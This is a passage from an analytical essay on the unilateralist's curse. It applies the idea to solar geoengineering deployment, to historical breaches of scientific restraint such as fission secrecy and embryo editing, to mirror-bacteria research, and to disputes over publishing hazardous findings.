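A state that starts spraying can stop, and in the early years the temperature would soon return to roughly what it would have been, as it did after Pinatubo. Because spraying must be constantly renewed, the state also has a chance to reconsider. Suppose each state makes a second, independent estimate after a year of spraying and continues only if the average of its two estimates is above zero. If the true value of spraying is −1, the chance that at least one of twenty naive states starts is 97 per cent, but the chance that at least one starts and continues is only 66 per cent. A year of real spraying would probably also be more informative than another year of modelling, which would lower the second figure further.

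Stopping gets harder the longer the programme runs, because carbon dioxide stays in the air far longer than the particles. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, cites calculations that if all emissions ceased, roughly 70 per cent of the extra carbon dioxide would remain in the air after a hundred years and 40 per cent after a thousand. If spraying had hidden a degree of warming for decades while emissions continued, a sudden stop would bring much of that warming back within years, an effect known as *termination shock*. By then, even states that had opposed the programme might want it to continue.

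The spraying may also do lasting damage indirectly. Weitzman lists as a drawback that it could weaken the resolve to cut emissions. Any extra carbon dioxide that countries emit as a result will remain after the spraying ends. Starting is therefore fairly easy to reverse at first but much harder later, so how cautious a state should be depends partly on whether it would stop in time.

### The free driver

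Weitzman's main concern was that states want different amounts of cooling. Emission cuts are expensive and benefit everyone, so each country is tempted to be a *free rider* and leave them to the others. But spraying is so cheap that the country that wants the most cooling can pay for all of it and impose it on everybody else, making that country a *free driver*.

In Weitzman's model, state $i$ prefers a level of spraying $x_i$, and the actual level is $y$. Each of its citizens suffers a loss that grows with the distance between the two:

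$$L_i(y) = \lambda\,(y - x_i)\ \text{ if } y \ge x_i, \qquad L_i(y) = (1-\lambda)\,(x_i - y)\ \text{ if } y < x_i.$$

The number $\lambda$ measures how bad too much geoengineering is relative to too little. If it is 3/4, a unit too much is three times as bad as a unit too little. Weitzman assumes that $\lambda$ is the same for everyone, that spraying costs nothing, and that no state can cancel what another has sprayed. Under these assumptions, the state with the highest $x_i$ sprays until it is satisfied, and everyone else gets more than they want.

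To find the best level for the world as a whole, consider raising $y$ slightly. Let $F(y)$ be the share of people who want no more than $y$. Each of them loses $\lambda$ per unit, while each of the others gains $1-\lambda$, so the total loss per person changes at the rate

$$\lambda F(y) - (1-\lambda)\,[1 - F(y)] = F(y) - (1-\lambda).$$

The increase is worthwhile as long as this is negative, which means that more than a share $\lambda$ of people want more spraying. That is also the condition for the increase to win a vote in which increases need a share $\lambda$ of the votes and decreases need $1-\lambda$. By Weitzman's theorem, a level minimises the world's total loss if and only if no other level can defeat it under this rule. If too much and too little spraying are equally bad, the rule becomes ordinary majority voting.

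Weitzman "somewhat arbitrarily" sets $\lambda$ at 3/4 as an illustration, so any increase in cooling needs a three-quarters majority. Suppose five states with equal populations want 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 degree of cooling. Four would vote for the first quarter of a degree, which is enough. Only three would vote to go on to half a degree, so the cooling stops at 0.25. Without the rule, the state that wants 1 degree would impose it, and the total loss would be three times as large as with no cooling.

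The proposal would give each country votes in proportion to its population, and an executive would penalise countries that broke the rules. Weitzman admits that this is almost surely naive. It does avoid one problem of unanimity, since a state already spraying couldn't veto a reduction that a quarter of the voters wanted. However, the model is static and doesn't account for termination shock. After decades of spraying, the speed of a reduction might matter as much as its size.

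### Conflict and misjudgement together

Each state in Weitzman's model knows exactly what it wants, so too much cooling results from differing preferences rather than a mistake, although Weitzman calls it a "type-I error". Remedies for the unilateralist's curse that rely on sharing information therefore don't help, but a vote, a payment, or a change in the free driver's circumstances could. In a model by McEvoy, McGinty and colleagues, countries that would suffer badly from a free driver's spraying have an extra reason to cut their own emissions, because the free driver then has less warming to offset.

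Real states would probably face both problems, because they have different climates and are uncertain about what the spraying would do. A state that misjudges the side effects may want an amount of cooling that is bad even for itself. In *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*, Gruener (2026) writes that after six decades of research nobody knows whether the world could ever use the technique responsibly, and proposes 45 research activities to find out.

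Suppose the best levels of cooling for twenty states average 0.5 degrees, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and each state misjudges its own best level, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the best levels and the errors follow bell curves and are independent, the state that wants the most cooling will aim for about 1.17 degrees on average, although only about 0.97 would be best for it. So the free driver, the only winner in Weitzman's model, cools more than is best even for itself. Mistakes matter much less under the three-quarters rule, where they would change the result only from about 0.30 to about 0.26 degrees.

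On the same figures, errors account for just under a third of the variation in what states say they want, so a state whose estimate is far above the average should defer by moving just under a third of the way towards it. If all the states had the same interests, it should move nearly all the way, and if none of them made mistakes, it shouldn't move at all. But states with conflicting interests have a reason to exaggerate, for instance by playing up the side effects of a policy they would dislike anyway, which makes their objections weaker evidence.

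### Free driving in the laboratory

Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues (2020), in *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, tested Weitzman's prediction with groups of six two-person teams. The instructions never mentioned the climate. In each group, two teams had an ideal group total of 2, two had 6 and two had 10, and everyone knew this. In each of fifteen rounds, every team started with 150 units of money and chose how much to add to the total. Each unit a team added cost it 4 units of money, and each unit of difference between the total and the team's ideal cost it 10.

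If a team wants a total of 10, it gains by adding another unit whenever the total is below 10, even if it pays the whole cost. The best total for the group is 6. Raising it from 6 to 7 benefits the two teams that want 10 but harms the other four.

The groups provided 9.8 on average, almost exactly what the theory predicts, and earned 82 per cent of the best possible surplus. The two teams with the highest ideal provided 86 per cent of the total. When Abatayo and colleagues let teams cancel each other's contributions, the average fell to about 6, but the total varied so much between rounds that the groups earned only 34 per cent of the best possible surplus.

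The free drivers did less damage than those percentages may suggest. If nobody had added anything, the groups would have earned about 75 per cent of the best possible surplus, so they were still better off with too much than with nothing. The exception was the teams that wanted 2, which earned 70 each at the predicted total of 10, compared with 130 if nobody had acted. Weitzman also notes that the world might be better off with the free driver's choice than with no spraying. However, his example rule treats too much as three times as bad as too little, while the experiment treated the two as equally bad.

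The experiment is good evidence that people with conflicting goals will act as free drivers when they can, but it can't show how often they would misjudge the effects, because every team knew the effects exactly. It also let each team act alone, and nobody could punish a team outside the game.

### How many states could act alone?

The political scientist Joshua Horton called unilateral geoengineering a "myth" in the title of a 2011 article. He argued that the success of one state's programme would depend on whether others were running their own, so the states would need to coordinate. Opponents could also counteract the cooling, for example by releasing fluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2014 Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental law, argued that warnings about lone actors focus too much on money. A state would need to run the programme for years and protect it from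 others who wanted to stop it, which requires much more power than buying aircraft does.

In *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, Horton, Smith and Keith (2025) count the states that could build the aircraft needed to cool the planet by 1 degree by mid-century. Such a programme would take between one and ten million tonnes of sulphur a year and roughly a hundred to several hundred aircraft of a kind that doesn't yet exist. The particles must reach the stratosphere, which begins at its highest altitude near the equator, and ordinary aircraft can't carry heavy loads that high. Only about ten states have the aerospace industry to build such a fleet: the United States, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, Russia, China, India and Brazil.

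Horton and colleagues conclude that only the United States and China could go ahead against strong opposition, because either one could pressure any of the other eight into stopping. India's drug industry, for example, depends on ingredients that China could withhold with little harm to itself. They don't think anyone can know in advance whether the United States and China could stop each other.

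The number of states strongly affects the risk of a mistake. The table uses the same bell-curve errors as before and assumes that all the states want the common good.

| Who can spray | Spraying worth −1 goes ahead | Spraying worth +1 never happens |
|---|---|---|
| Any of twenty states | 96.8% | almost never |
| Any of ten states | 82% | almost never |
| The United States or China, each acting alone | 29% | 2.5% |
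| The United States and China only if both agree | 2.5% | 29% |

Cutting the number of states from twenty to two removes most of the risk, but at 29 per cent it is still almost twice the 16 per cent for a single state. The real figure could be nearer 2.5 per cent if the superpowers can stop each other, but nobody knows whether they can. The table also leaves out their rivalry. *Solar Geoengineering as a Status Symbol in International Politics* (Horton, 2026) suggests that a state might spray partly to display its power, which would make larger programmes more likely. *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026) likewise finds that states and companies increasingly seem to be seeking a strategic edge. A superpower with these motives could start a harmful programme even if it had judged the climate effects correctly.

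Horton and colleagues support their argument with three Cold War cases that are less reassuring than the paper suggests. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Despite heavy pressure, France continued atmospheric tests until 1974 and China until 1980, and American technical help seems to have been important in getting both to test underground instead. If superpower opposition took that long to stop a spraying programme, it would already have been changing the climate for a decade or more.

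In another case, a superpower acted alone. The US Air Force planned to put hundreds of millions of tiny copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals. Astronomers objected, and the Soviet Union threatened to destroy the needles. The United States evidently thought the threat was a bluff and released the needles in 1963.

### Could more states act after all?

Horton and colleagues' conclusion applies to a large, fast programme, which they don't consider sensible. They leave out programmes that build up slowly and those that spray only near the poles, where the particles don't have to go as high. A study cited in *Uptake of stratospheric species on minerals proposed for stratospheric aerosol injection* (2026) found that spraying at high latitudes and low altitudes is feasible with existing aircraft. If so, a state wouldn't need its own aerospace industry, but it would still have to withstand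 any opposition from the superpowers.

Reynolds and Wagner, in *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering*, go further and explore whether environmental groups and other private actors could do the spraying with many small balloons. This is hard to imagine at full scale. If each balloon carried ten kilograms, lifting even a million tonnes a year would take a hundred million balloons, or more than a quarter of a million a day. Nobody could do that in secret, and governments could easily stop it on the ground.

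*The Geoengineering Put* offers a better reason to worry about smaller states. It argues that one country could afford to spray alone, and that the countries suffering most from the heat have the strongest reason to. If their threat is credible, others may agree to a joint programme first, to have some say in it. A desperate state could then bring about the spraying without launching an aircraft. This would be a clear case of differing preferences, but a state that had misjudged the benefits could make the same threat.

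Writing for SRM360, a website about reflecting sunlight, Horton agrees in *Unilateral Deployment* (2024) that a coalition is more likely to act than a lone state. A lone state would immediately face sanctions or even military strikes, while the benefits would be uncertain, take years to appear and go to the whole world. But coalitions don't always protect against mistakes. As with the ten groups considering a movement for AI rights, an over-optimistic state could often find a partner among the ten capable states. A coalition that has to include both superpowers would be much safer in this respect, though other countries might consider it no fairer.

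Horton wrote or co-wrote much of the case that unilateral action is unlikely, so its different versions shouldn't count as independent estimates. The view still seems to hold up, and the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reported in November that a researcher had again found a lone actor unlikely. But that conclusion depends on the United States and China caring enough to object. If neither did, as Horton and colleagues acknowledge, other capable states would have much more freedom, and the relevant number of states would be closer to ten than to two.

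### Make Sunsets and Stardust

Two startups have made private action a practical question. Make Sunsets sells "cooling credits" to the public. It has sent up balloons carrying sulphur dioxide since 2022, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, which doesn't name the company. It didn't need the world's agreement, and in that sense it is a unilateral actor. But a few balloons can't measurably change the planet's temperature, and GAO describes the technology for doing so as immature. Any serious harm would have to be indirect, for example if the launches turned the public against careful research. By December 2026 the company had only enough cash for another 13 months, according to Kloosterman (2026), in *What happened to Make Sunsets?*

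Stardust Solutions, an American-Israeli company, has much larger ambitions and plans to build a complete system by 2030. It raised $60 million for this in October 2025, bringing its total to $75 million (Heatmap News, *Stardust Solutions, a Geoengineering Startup, Raises $60 Million*). It had also been lobbying Congress, as Hiar and Mathiesen (2025) first reported in *Geoengineering startup has been secretly lobbying Congress for months*. Its law firm had failed to disclose the lobbying and blamed a clerical error.

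In April 2026 Stardust published a voluntary code of conduct and a list of safety requirements, such as harmless materials and a system that operators can scale up or down. Independent experts criticised the company in SRM360's *Stardust Publishes New Details on Its Climate Cooling Plans*. Shuchi Talati, who runs an organisation that promotes public deliberation on solar geoengineering, objected that nobody outside the company could verify whether it kept to its principles. Marianna Linz, an atmospheric scientist, said the company was already violating them by claiming to be transparent while keeping its research secret.

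The company answered part of this criticism a month later. E&E News' *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed* describes the particles as spheres of amorphous silica half a micron across, which aircraft would release about 11 miles up. Stardust's technical paper, *Composite sub-micron solid particles* (2026), estimates that spreading ten million tonnes a year would take about 500 aircraft, and sets a cost target of at most a few dollars per kilogram. At that scale, each dollar per kilogram adds $10 billion a year. Spreading that much would therefore be a project for governments, even by the figures of a company with an interest in making the technique look affordable.

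Stardust says it wants governments as its customers and won't spray on its own initiative, but it could still increase the number of states able to act. Horton and colleagues count about ten because so few can build the aircraft. If Stardust sold the whole system, any state that could pay for it and withstand the opposition could act. If its customers all relied on Stardust's own studies, the same errors could affect all their decisions, and the company would profit if they decided to go ahead.

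Scientists and funders are still far from agreement. In October 2026 more than 250 people met in Reykjavik to discuss deliberate intervention in the climate, and Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a field deeply divided over money, governance and whether to go ahead. In December, *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (Kushnir et al., 2026) argued that engineered particles could help build the measuring tools that any decision would need. One co-author, the law professor Matthew Waxman, consults for Stardust. Whatever the company's motives, better measurement would be useful because it would reduce states' errors.

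Stardust's leaders have consistently said they would allow the technology's use only if "a national government" decided that it was safe and necessary, according to *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules* (Hiar, 2026). Taken literally, this means one government's approval would be enough. The company would give up the power to act alone but pass it to whichever government viewed the spraying most favourably.

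## What happens when one scientist breaks a shared restraint?

No state has yet had to decide whether to cool the planet, but scientists have faced similar choices since the 1930s. A field agrees, formally or by custom, to hold back from a dangerous step, and then one member goes ahead. In the model, that member is a well-meaning optimist who has misjudged the step. Real scientists may also want to be first or to make money. One way to tell these motives apart is to ask whether the scientist would have been just as happy for someone else to take the step. Someone who cares only about the common good usually has no reason to mind who takes it.

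| Case | The restraint | Who went ahead | Could anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission, 1939 | A request to withhold results on neutrons | Frédéric Joliot's team | No |
| Gene therapy, 1980 | Rules requiring a committee's approval | Martin Cline | No, but it affected only two patients |
| Iron in the ocean, 2012 | International agreements against it, except for research | Russ George | No, but the effect faded within months |
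| Embryo editing, 2018 | Wide agreement that it was too early | He Jiankui | No, and the children can pass the changes on |
| Stratospheric balloon, 2022 | A custom of seeking public consent first | Andrew Lockley | No, but the amount was negligible |

No one is known to have broken either of two other restraints: the pause in some genetic engineering that American biologists called for in 1974, and the current effort to prevent the creation of mirror-image bacteria.

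### Joliot's refusal

In December 1938 scientists discovered that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, a process called fission. If each split released more neutrons, those could split further nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction might drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had moved to New York, had been worrying about chain reactions for five years. In 1935, according to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), he had proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists found the idea of secrecy alien. They also thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the versions he then had in mind.

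On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a team in Paris. He warned of bombs that would be particularly dangerous "in the hands of certain governments", but he made no definite request and said only that he would send a cable if the Americans decided to stop publishing. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, also wrote to Joliot. He described his own work on uranium and didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March Joliot's team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

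The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. Szilard and another refugee, Edward Teller, wanted to keep it secret. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he said he would accept the majority's wish and asked the *Physical Review* to delay their papers. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion and that secrecy would work, but he also agreed to cooperate. Both men did what Bostrom and colleagues recommend, which is to comply in action and defy in thought.

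By early April the plan had the support of a laboratory in Washington and two leading British physicists. Scientists would still send their papers to journals to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. The French were the main group that still had to agree. Joliot cabled that his opinion was "to publish now", and the Columbia group then gave up and published too. In their next paper, the French group estimated that each fission releases three or four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5), which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. After reading the paper, a British physicist decided to warn his government, and three German scientists wrote to theirs.

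Joliot explained himself in a letter to Szilard later that month. He agreed with the principle of a pact, but thought it would work only if it covered every laboratory able to study the question, and pointed out that the press had already explained how much energy was at stake. He wrote that these were his only reasons, but his colleagues remembered others. According to Weart, Joliot had little sympathy with secrecy, and the team feared that others would publish first and leave it struggling to raise money for nuclear power. The team had also heard of American press reports that wrongly suggested the Washington group had beaten them to the discovery.

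The French reasoned that someone else would do it anyway, because they wrongly believed that scientists everywhere were working on the problem. Weart finds that only the Columbia group was doing a similar experiment, and it was holding its results back. Finney (2007), in *Joseph Rotblat*, adds that Rotblat also did the experiment in Warsaw in early 1939. Joliot's mistake was understandable, though, because Fermi's letter had given him good reason to think that Columbia would publish.

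Joliot wasn't unusually optimistic about the danger either. Fermi and Bohr also thought a bomb was a remote prospect, because nobody had seriously considered separating enough of the rare form of uranium that a bomb needs. Unlike Joliot, they agreed to hold off despite their doubts. The case fits the structure of the curse because one team's refusal ended everybody's restraint, but mistrust and the wish to be first explain that refusal better than a private misjudgement does.

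### Rotblat, and the secrecy of 1940

Rotblat is closer to the actor in the model. He kept the idea of a bomb to himself until war broke out and then took it to a colleague in private, which would not have won him fame. But his decision to speak probably mattered less than Bostrom and colleagues suggest when they write that it triggered Britain's bomb project. According to Finney, Rotblat told James Chadwick, his superior at Liverpool, in late November 1939 that an effective bomb would need fast neutrons. Chadwick soon had him make the necessary measurements, but Chadwick may already have had the idea. The physicist who read the French paper had also decided months earlier to warn the British government.

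According to CERN Courier, the circumstances in which Rotblat left the American bomb project in 1944 were far more complicated than the moralistic account he published forty years later suggests.

Szilard's plan worked at the second attempt. After September 1939 scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but the Americans carried on. Szilard held back a paper of his own on how to build a reactor. He also wanted Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs so few neutrons that it could be used in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper, but kept the result secret when George Pegram, a senior colleague, asked him to. German physicists later concluded, wrongly, that carbon wouldn't work, so they turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never got enough of it. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the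 war.

The worst lapse of 1940 came in June, when Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley published their discovery of neptunium. They didn't realise they had a decision to make, because they didn't see that the discovery was the first step towards plutonium, which offered the easiest route to a bomb. But Finney records that Rotblat worked out from their paper that the next element would probably undergo fission. Advice about over-optimism would not have stopped McMillan and Abelson, because they had not estimated the danger.

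The protests over their paper helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, persuade journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of physicists before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled everything that American physicists published on fission. Breit expected the withheld papers to be printed eventually with their original dates, so that authors would still get credit. Weart attributes the success mainly to the war, which seems right. Ernest Lawrence, one of the leading scientists whose agreement Breit sought, wrote that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier. Breit also had an easier task than Szilard, because the main European groups had already stopped publishing on fission and nearly all important American physics papers passed through one editor's office.

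### A pause with an end date

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried that an altered virus or bacterium might escape from a laboratory and make people ill. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied until February 1975, when researchers met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to agree on safety rules. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued its own rules, which ranked experiments by risk.

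The Asilomar meeting was less orderly than its reputation suggests. The historian Luis Campos calls it "incredibly messy and human" (quoted in Ornes, 2026, *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*). Nobel prizewinners argued on both sides, and the participants didn't start on guidelines until the lawyers brought up liability.

The end date probably helped a lot. Suppose a hundred laboratories can do a risky experiment, and each has a 1 per cent chance per year of going ahead despite a pause. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 44 per cent over seven months, but 99.996 per cent over ten years. An end date also makes waiting easier, since an ambitious researcher loses only a few months and can expect rivals to lose the same. And the pause covered only some experiments, so most people in the field could keep working.

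### Cline, He, George and Lockley

In 1980 Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, put new genes into bone marrow cells from two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. His university's review committee hadn't approved the experiment. Cline may well have sincerely believed it could help the patients. Neither got better, and neither seems to have been harmed, but he had to give up a senior post and lost federal funding. The two patients bore nearly all the risk, so the case is mainly about consent and medical ethics, and it would have been just as troubling if nobody else could have done the experiment.

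Embryo editing looks more like the curse, because by 2018 many laboratories could do it and nearly all had stopped short of a pregnancy. In 2015, the organisers of an international summit had said it would be irresponsible to go further until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. In November 2018, He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos his team had edited to resist HIV. The twins' father had the virus, and the stated aim was to protect the children.

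But clinics can already stop a father from infecting his child with HIV by washing the sperm. The benefit was tiny compared with the risk of unintended changes that the girls might pass on to their own children, and it is hard to believe that the team honestly misjudged this by so much. A Chinese court found that the team had forged ethics documents and acted for fame and profit, and it sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison. Several American scientists had known of his plans. Some advised against going ahead, but none warned the public.

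His punishment didn't end interest in the technique. In 2025 two American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, announced plans to develop embryo editing, and Preventive raised about $30 million for it. Both said they would study its safety first. They are at least working openly, so critics can object before a baby is born instead of afterwards. But their investors stand to lose money if the research shows that nobody should ever use the technique, which gives the companies a reason to read the evidence favourably.

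Russ George, an American businessman, also had money at stake. In 2012 he and a company funded by a Haida village on Canada's Pacific coast put about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate into the ocean. They hoped to feed plankton, revive the salmon and sell credits for the carbon the plankton absorbed. The bloom faded within months, and its effect on the salmon remains disputed. Canadian officials investigated, and the company parted ways with George the following year.

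In September 2022, Andrew Lockley, an independent British researcher, released a few hundred grams of sulphur dioxide from a high-altitude balloon in what he described as an equipment test. Like the launches by Make Sunsets, it was far too small to affect the climate. A Harvard team had spent years preparing a balloon experiment overseen by an advisory committee, but it called off a test flight in Sweden in 2021 after Saami leaders and environmental groups objected, and it never released any particles. The custom of restraint stopped the more accountable researchers but not the one who had no institution to answer to. The model predicts this kind of selection, although the Harvard team held back because other people objected, not because it had judged the experiment harmful.

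### Which breaches does the model explain?

None of these cases is a clean example of the curse. He Jiankui and George stood to gain personally, Joliot's team feared losing a race, and Cline's experiment endangered only his patients. Rotblat and Lockley come closest to being well-meaning optimists, but it isn't clear that either had much effect.

As with Austin's rabbits, famous breaches are a selected sample. A sincere researcher who publishes something mildly harmful on an obscure topic won't become famous, even if this happens often. Restraint that holds is even harder to see. Weart could reconstruct the secrecy of 1940 only because collections of private papers had become available and some of the physicists agreed to interviews. So the cases can't show how often restraint fails or how many failures are honest mistakes, but they are more useful as evidence of what helps.

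A restraint evidently isn't secure just because few people are able to break it. Two or three groups could do the fission experiment, and the attempt at secrecy collapsed within weeks, while many laboratories could edit embryos for years before one of them started a pregnancy. The reward for being first seems to matter more. It also weakens sanctions, because the threat of prison does little to deter someone who expects a prize. He Jiankui had prepared videos to announce his results and appears to have expected praise. Breit's committee was more effective because it saw each paper before publication, when it could still prevent the harm.

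### Mirror-image bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things, such as proteins and DNA, could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth uses one form almost exclusively, and a *mirror bacterium* would be made entirely of the other. Immune systems, antibiotics and the viruses that infect bacteria might all fail against it, in which case it could spread unchecked through people, crops and wild animals.

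In 2019 some thirty synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest daring projects for the US National Science Foundation, and they chose mirror bacteria. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," the biologist John Glass told Ornes. The foundation gave a group of researchers $4 million, according to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026). The participants all made the same error, so deferring to colleagues would only have made each of them keener. Glass recalls that the meeting included no immunologist or infectious disease specialist who might have corrected it. Chemists at Purdue University had pointed out the danger in 1992, but the field hadn't taken it seriously.

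Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, began reading about the risk from mirror cells after 2019. In February 2022 he described it to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman consulted leading ecologists and immunologists with the same hope, but none could reassure him. By early 2024 a larger group was asking experts to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten human existence. The group included Kate Adamala, who had shared the 2019 grant. That December, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* along with a 299-page technical report.

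The signatures aren't 38 independent estimates, because one philanthropic funder, now called Coefficient Giving, paid for Esvelt's early research and also supports the non-profit that some of the scientists later founded. But inviting outsiders to refute the claim was a much better check than collecting more signatures would have been.

So far the restraint has held. Nobody appears to be trying to build a mirror bacterium, according to BBC Science Focus's *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (July 2026). In *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, Glickstein (2026) estimates that scientists might be able to build one in ten to thirty years. Several funders, including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, have said they won't fund work towards one. A UNESCO committee has recommended a global moratorium, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board wants international guardrails in place well before mirror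 life becomes possible. As of February 2026, though, Ireland saw no sign of a formal moratorium by major scientific bodies.

Conditions for restraint are better than they were in 1939. A mirror bacterium would have few uses, so being first to make one would bring little reward. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also reports that leading scientists in China, the United States and Europe, including some who had been trying to make one, agree that nobody should. The project would be complicated and expensive, which gives funders the power to stop it.

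The main weakness is that this restraint has no end date. Participants at a 2025 conference signed a statement opposing the creation of mirror life unless research shows convincingly that it would not pose severe risks. The restraint could therefore have to last for decades while the technology gets cheaper. If only five groups could build a mirror bacterium, and each had a 1 per cent chance per year of trying, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one would try within twenty years. Deliberate misuse is another danger. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* reports that the Harvard geneticist George Church thinks someone "sufficiently mischievous" could already start from published work. Writing for Think Global Health, several of the scientists behind the 2024 warning argue that self-restraint has to become durable policy, because it is hard to see how to stop a determined bad actor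 once the technology exists.

Some scientists think the danger is exaggerated. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus that short chains of mirror-image amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in animals, and that several common antibiotics should work on mirror cells. Researchers can test such claims without making a mirror bacterium, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, is offering grants for this work. Even a sceptic has little reason to build the organism, so the dispute weakens the restraint less than one might expect.

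The harder disagreement is about the steps that lead up to a mirror cell. A mirror version of the *ribosome*, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, could make useful drugs more efficiently, but it would also supply a critical component of a mirror cell. Adamala would draw the line at the mirror ribosome. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror molecules, thinks the ribosome is worth developing and that a living mirror organism is far beyond present science. Sebastian Oehm, who co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, wants a line well short of the final step, so that a small violation doesn't leave the world at risk.

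The unilateralist's curse is most likely to operate with the mirror ribosome, a step towards a mirror bacterium. Almost every laboratory thinks making the bacterium is a bad idea, but a competent and well-meaning one could easily decide that the ribosome is worthwhile. If just one laboratory published a working method, it would not have broken any agreement against creating mirror life, yet everyone else would be a large step closer to being able to create it.

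## Who should decide whether a dangerous finding is published?

A laboratory that had made a mirror ribosome would still have to decide whether to publish the method. Publication fits the pure model of the unilateralist's curse more closely than most risky steps do. Anyone who holds a finding can release it with almost no effort, and nobody can make it secret again. Most holders also share the aim of benefiting science and disagree only about how likely someone is to misuse the result. The fit isn't perfect, because researchers also gain credit by publishing.

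Bostrom calls this danger an *information hazard*, the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it.

### Asking for advice can leak the secret

An actor unsure about a finding would normally ask others, but each person it asks can then release the finding. Suppose publication is worth −1 and the people who know about the finding decide by majority vote, with the same bell-curve errors as before. Suppose also that each person the discoverer consults has a 2 per cent chance of leaking it, whatever the vote.

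| People who know | Majority wrongly favours publication | Finding gets out, by vote or by leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 10.4% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 10.6% |
| 7 | 1.5% | 12.7% |
| 21 | 0.01% | 33% |

Consulting two people helps, and consulting four is about as good. Consulting twenty is twice as risky as asking nobody, even though the vote is then almost never wrong. The table also assumes that everyone accepts the vote's result. If five people know and each follows their own judgement, the finding gets out 58 per cent of the time, so a discoverer should choose advisers for their discretion as well as their expertise.

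### The hydrogen bomb article

Bostrom and colleagues write that until the late 1970s probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and that each had decided not to reveal it. In fact, five had tested one by 1968. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed that nuclear secrecy fuelled the Cold War by leaving policy to a small security elite. The journalist Howard Morland worked out the mechanism for them from unclassified sources and interviews. The staff accepted that the article might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa to get the bomb, but thought that undermining the secrecy was worth that risk.

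A draft reached the Department of Energy in early 1979, and the government went to court. In March Judge Robert Warren blocked publication. He reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would restrict its freedom of speech, while wrongly ruling against the government could lead to nuclear annihilation.

The ban lasted six months. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had worked out much the same mechanism from public sources. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article that November. The court could stop one magazine but not everyone else who could read the same sources, and readers could infer from the lawsuit that Morland had got something right.

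The governments' silence was weak evidence that publication would harm the world, because each had a military interest in keeping the secret. Nobody has publicly traced any country's bomb to the article, though a government that had used it probably wouldn't say so.

### Four disputes over viruses

In 2001 Australian researchers published a study of a modified mousepox virus in the *Journal of Virology*. They had been looking for a way to make mice infertile, but the virus killed them, including some that had been vaccinated. Mousepox doesn't infect people, but it is related to smallpox, and critics feared that the result would help someone make a smallpox virus that could overcome the vaccine.

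The next year, *Science* published a paper by Eckard Wimmer's team in New York State, who had made infectious poliovirus from its published genetic sequence. A member of Congress introduced a resolution criticising the journal. In both cases the authors or the editors could have held the paper back, but if the editors alone had refused, the authors could have submitted it to another journal.

These disputes and the anthrax letters of 2001 led a group of editors, scientists and officials to meet in January 2003. They agreed that if an editor concludes that a paper's potential harm outweighs its benefit, the paper "should be modified, or not be published". *Science*, *Nature* and other journals printed the group's statement the following month. Each journal still made its own decisions, and in the following years journals hardly ever refused a paper on these grounds.

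The hardest test of who should decide came in 2011, over research on H5N1, a bird flu that has killed about half the people known to have caught it but rarely spreads between people. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each made a virus that carried H5N1's key features and spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Fouchier's team submitted its paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka's submitted to *Nature*.

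The US government consulted its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, whose advice was not binding. In late 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals leave out the details someone would need to repeat the work. In February 2012 experts meeting at the World Health Organization favoured full publication after a delay. The board reviewed revised manuscripts in March and voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full within three months.

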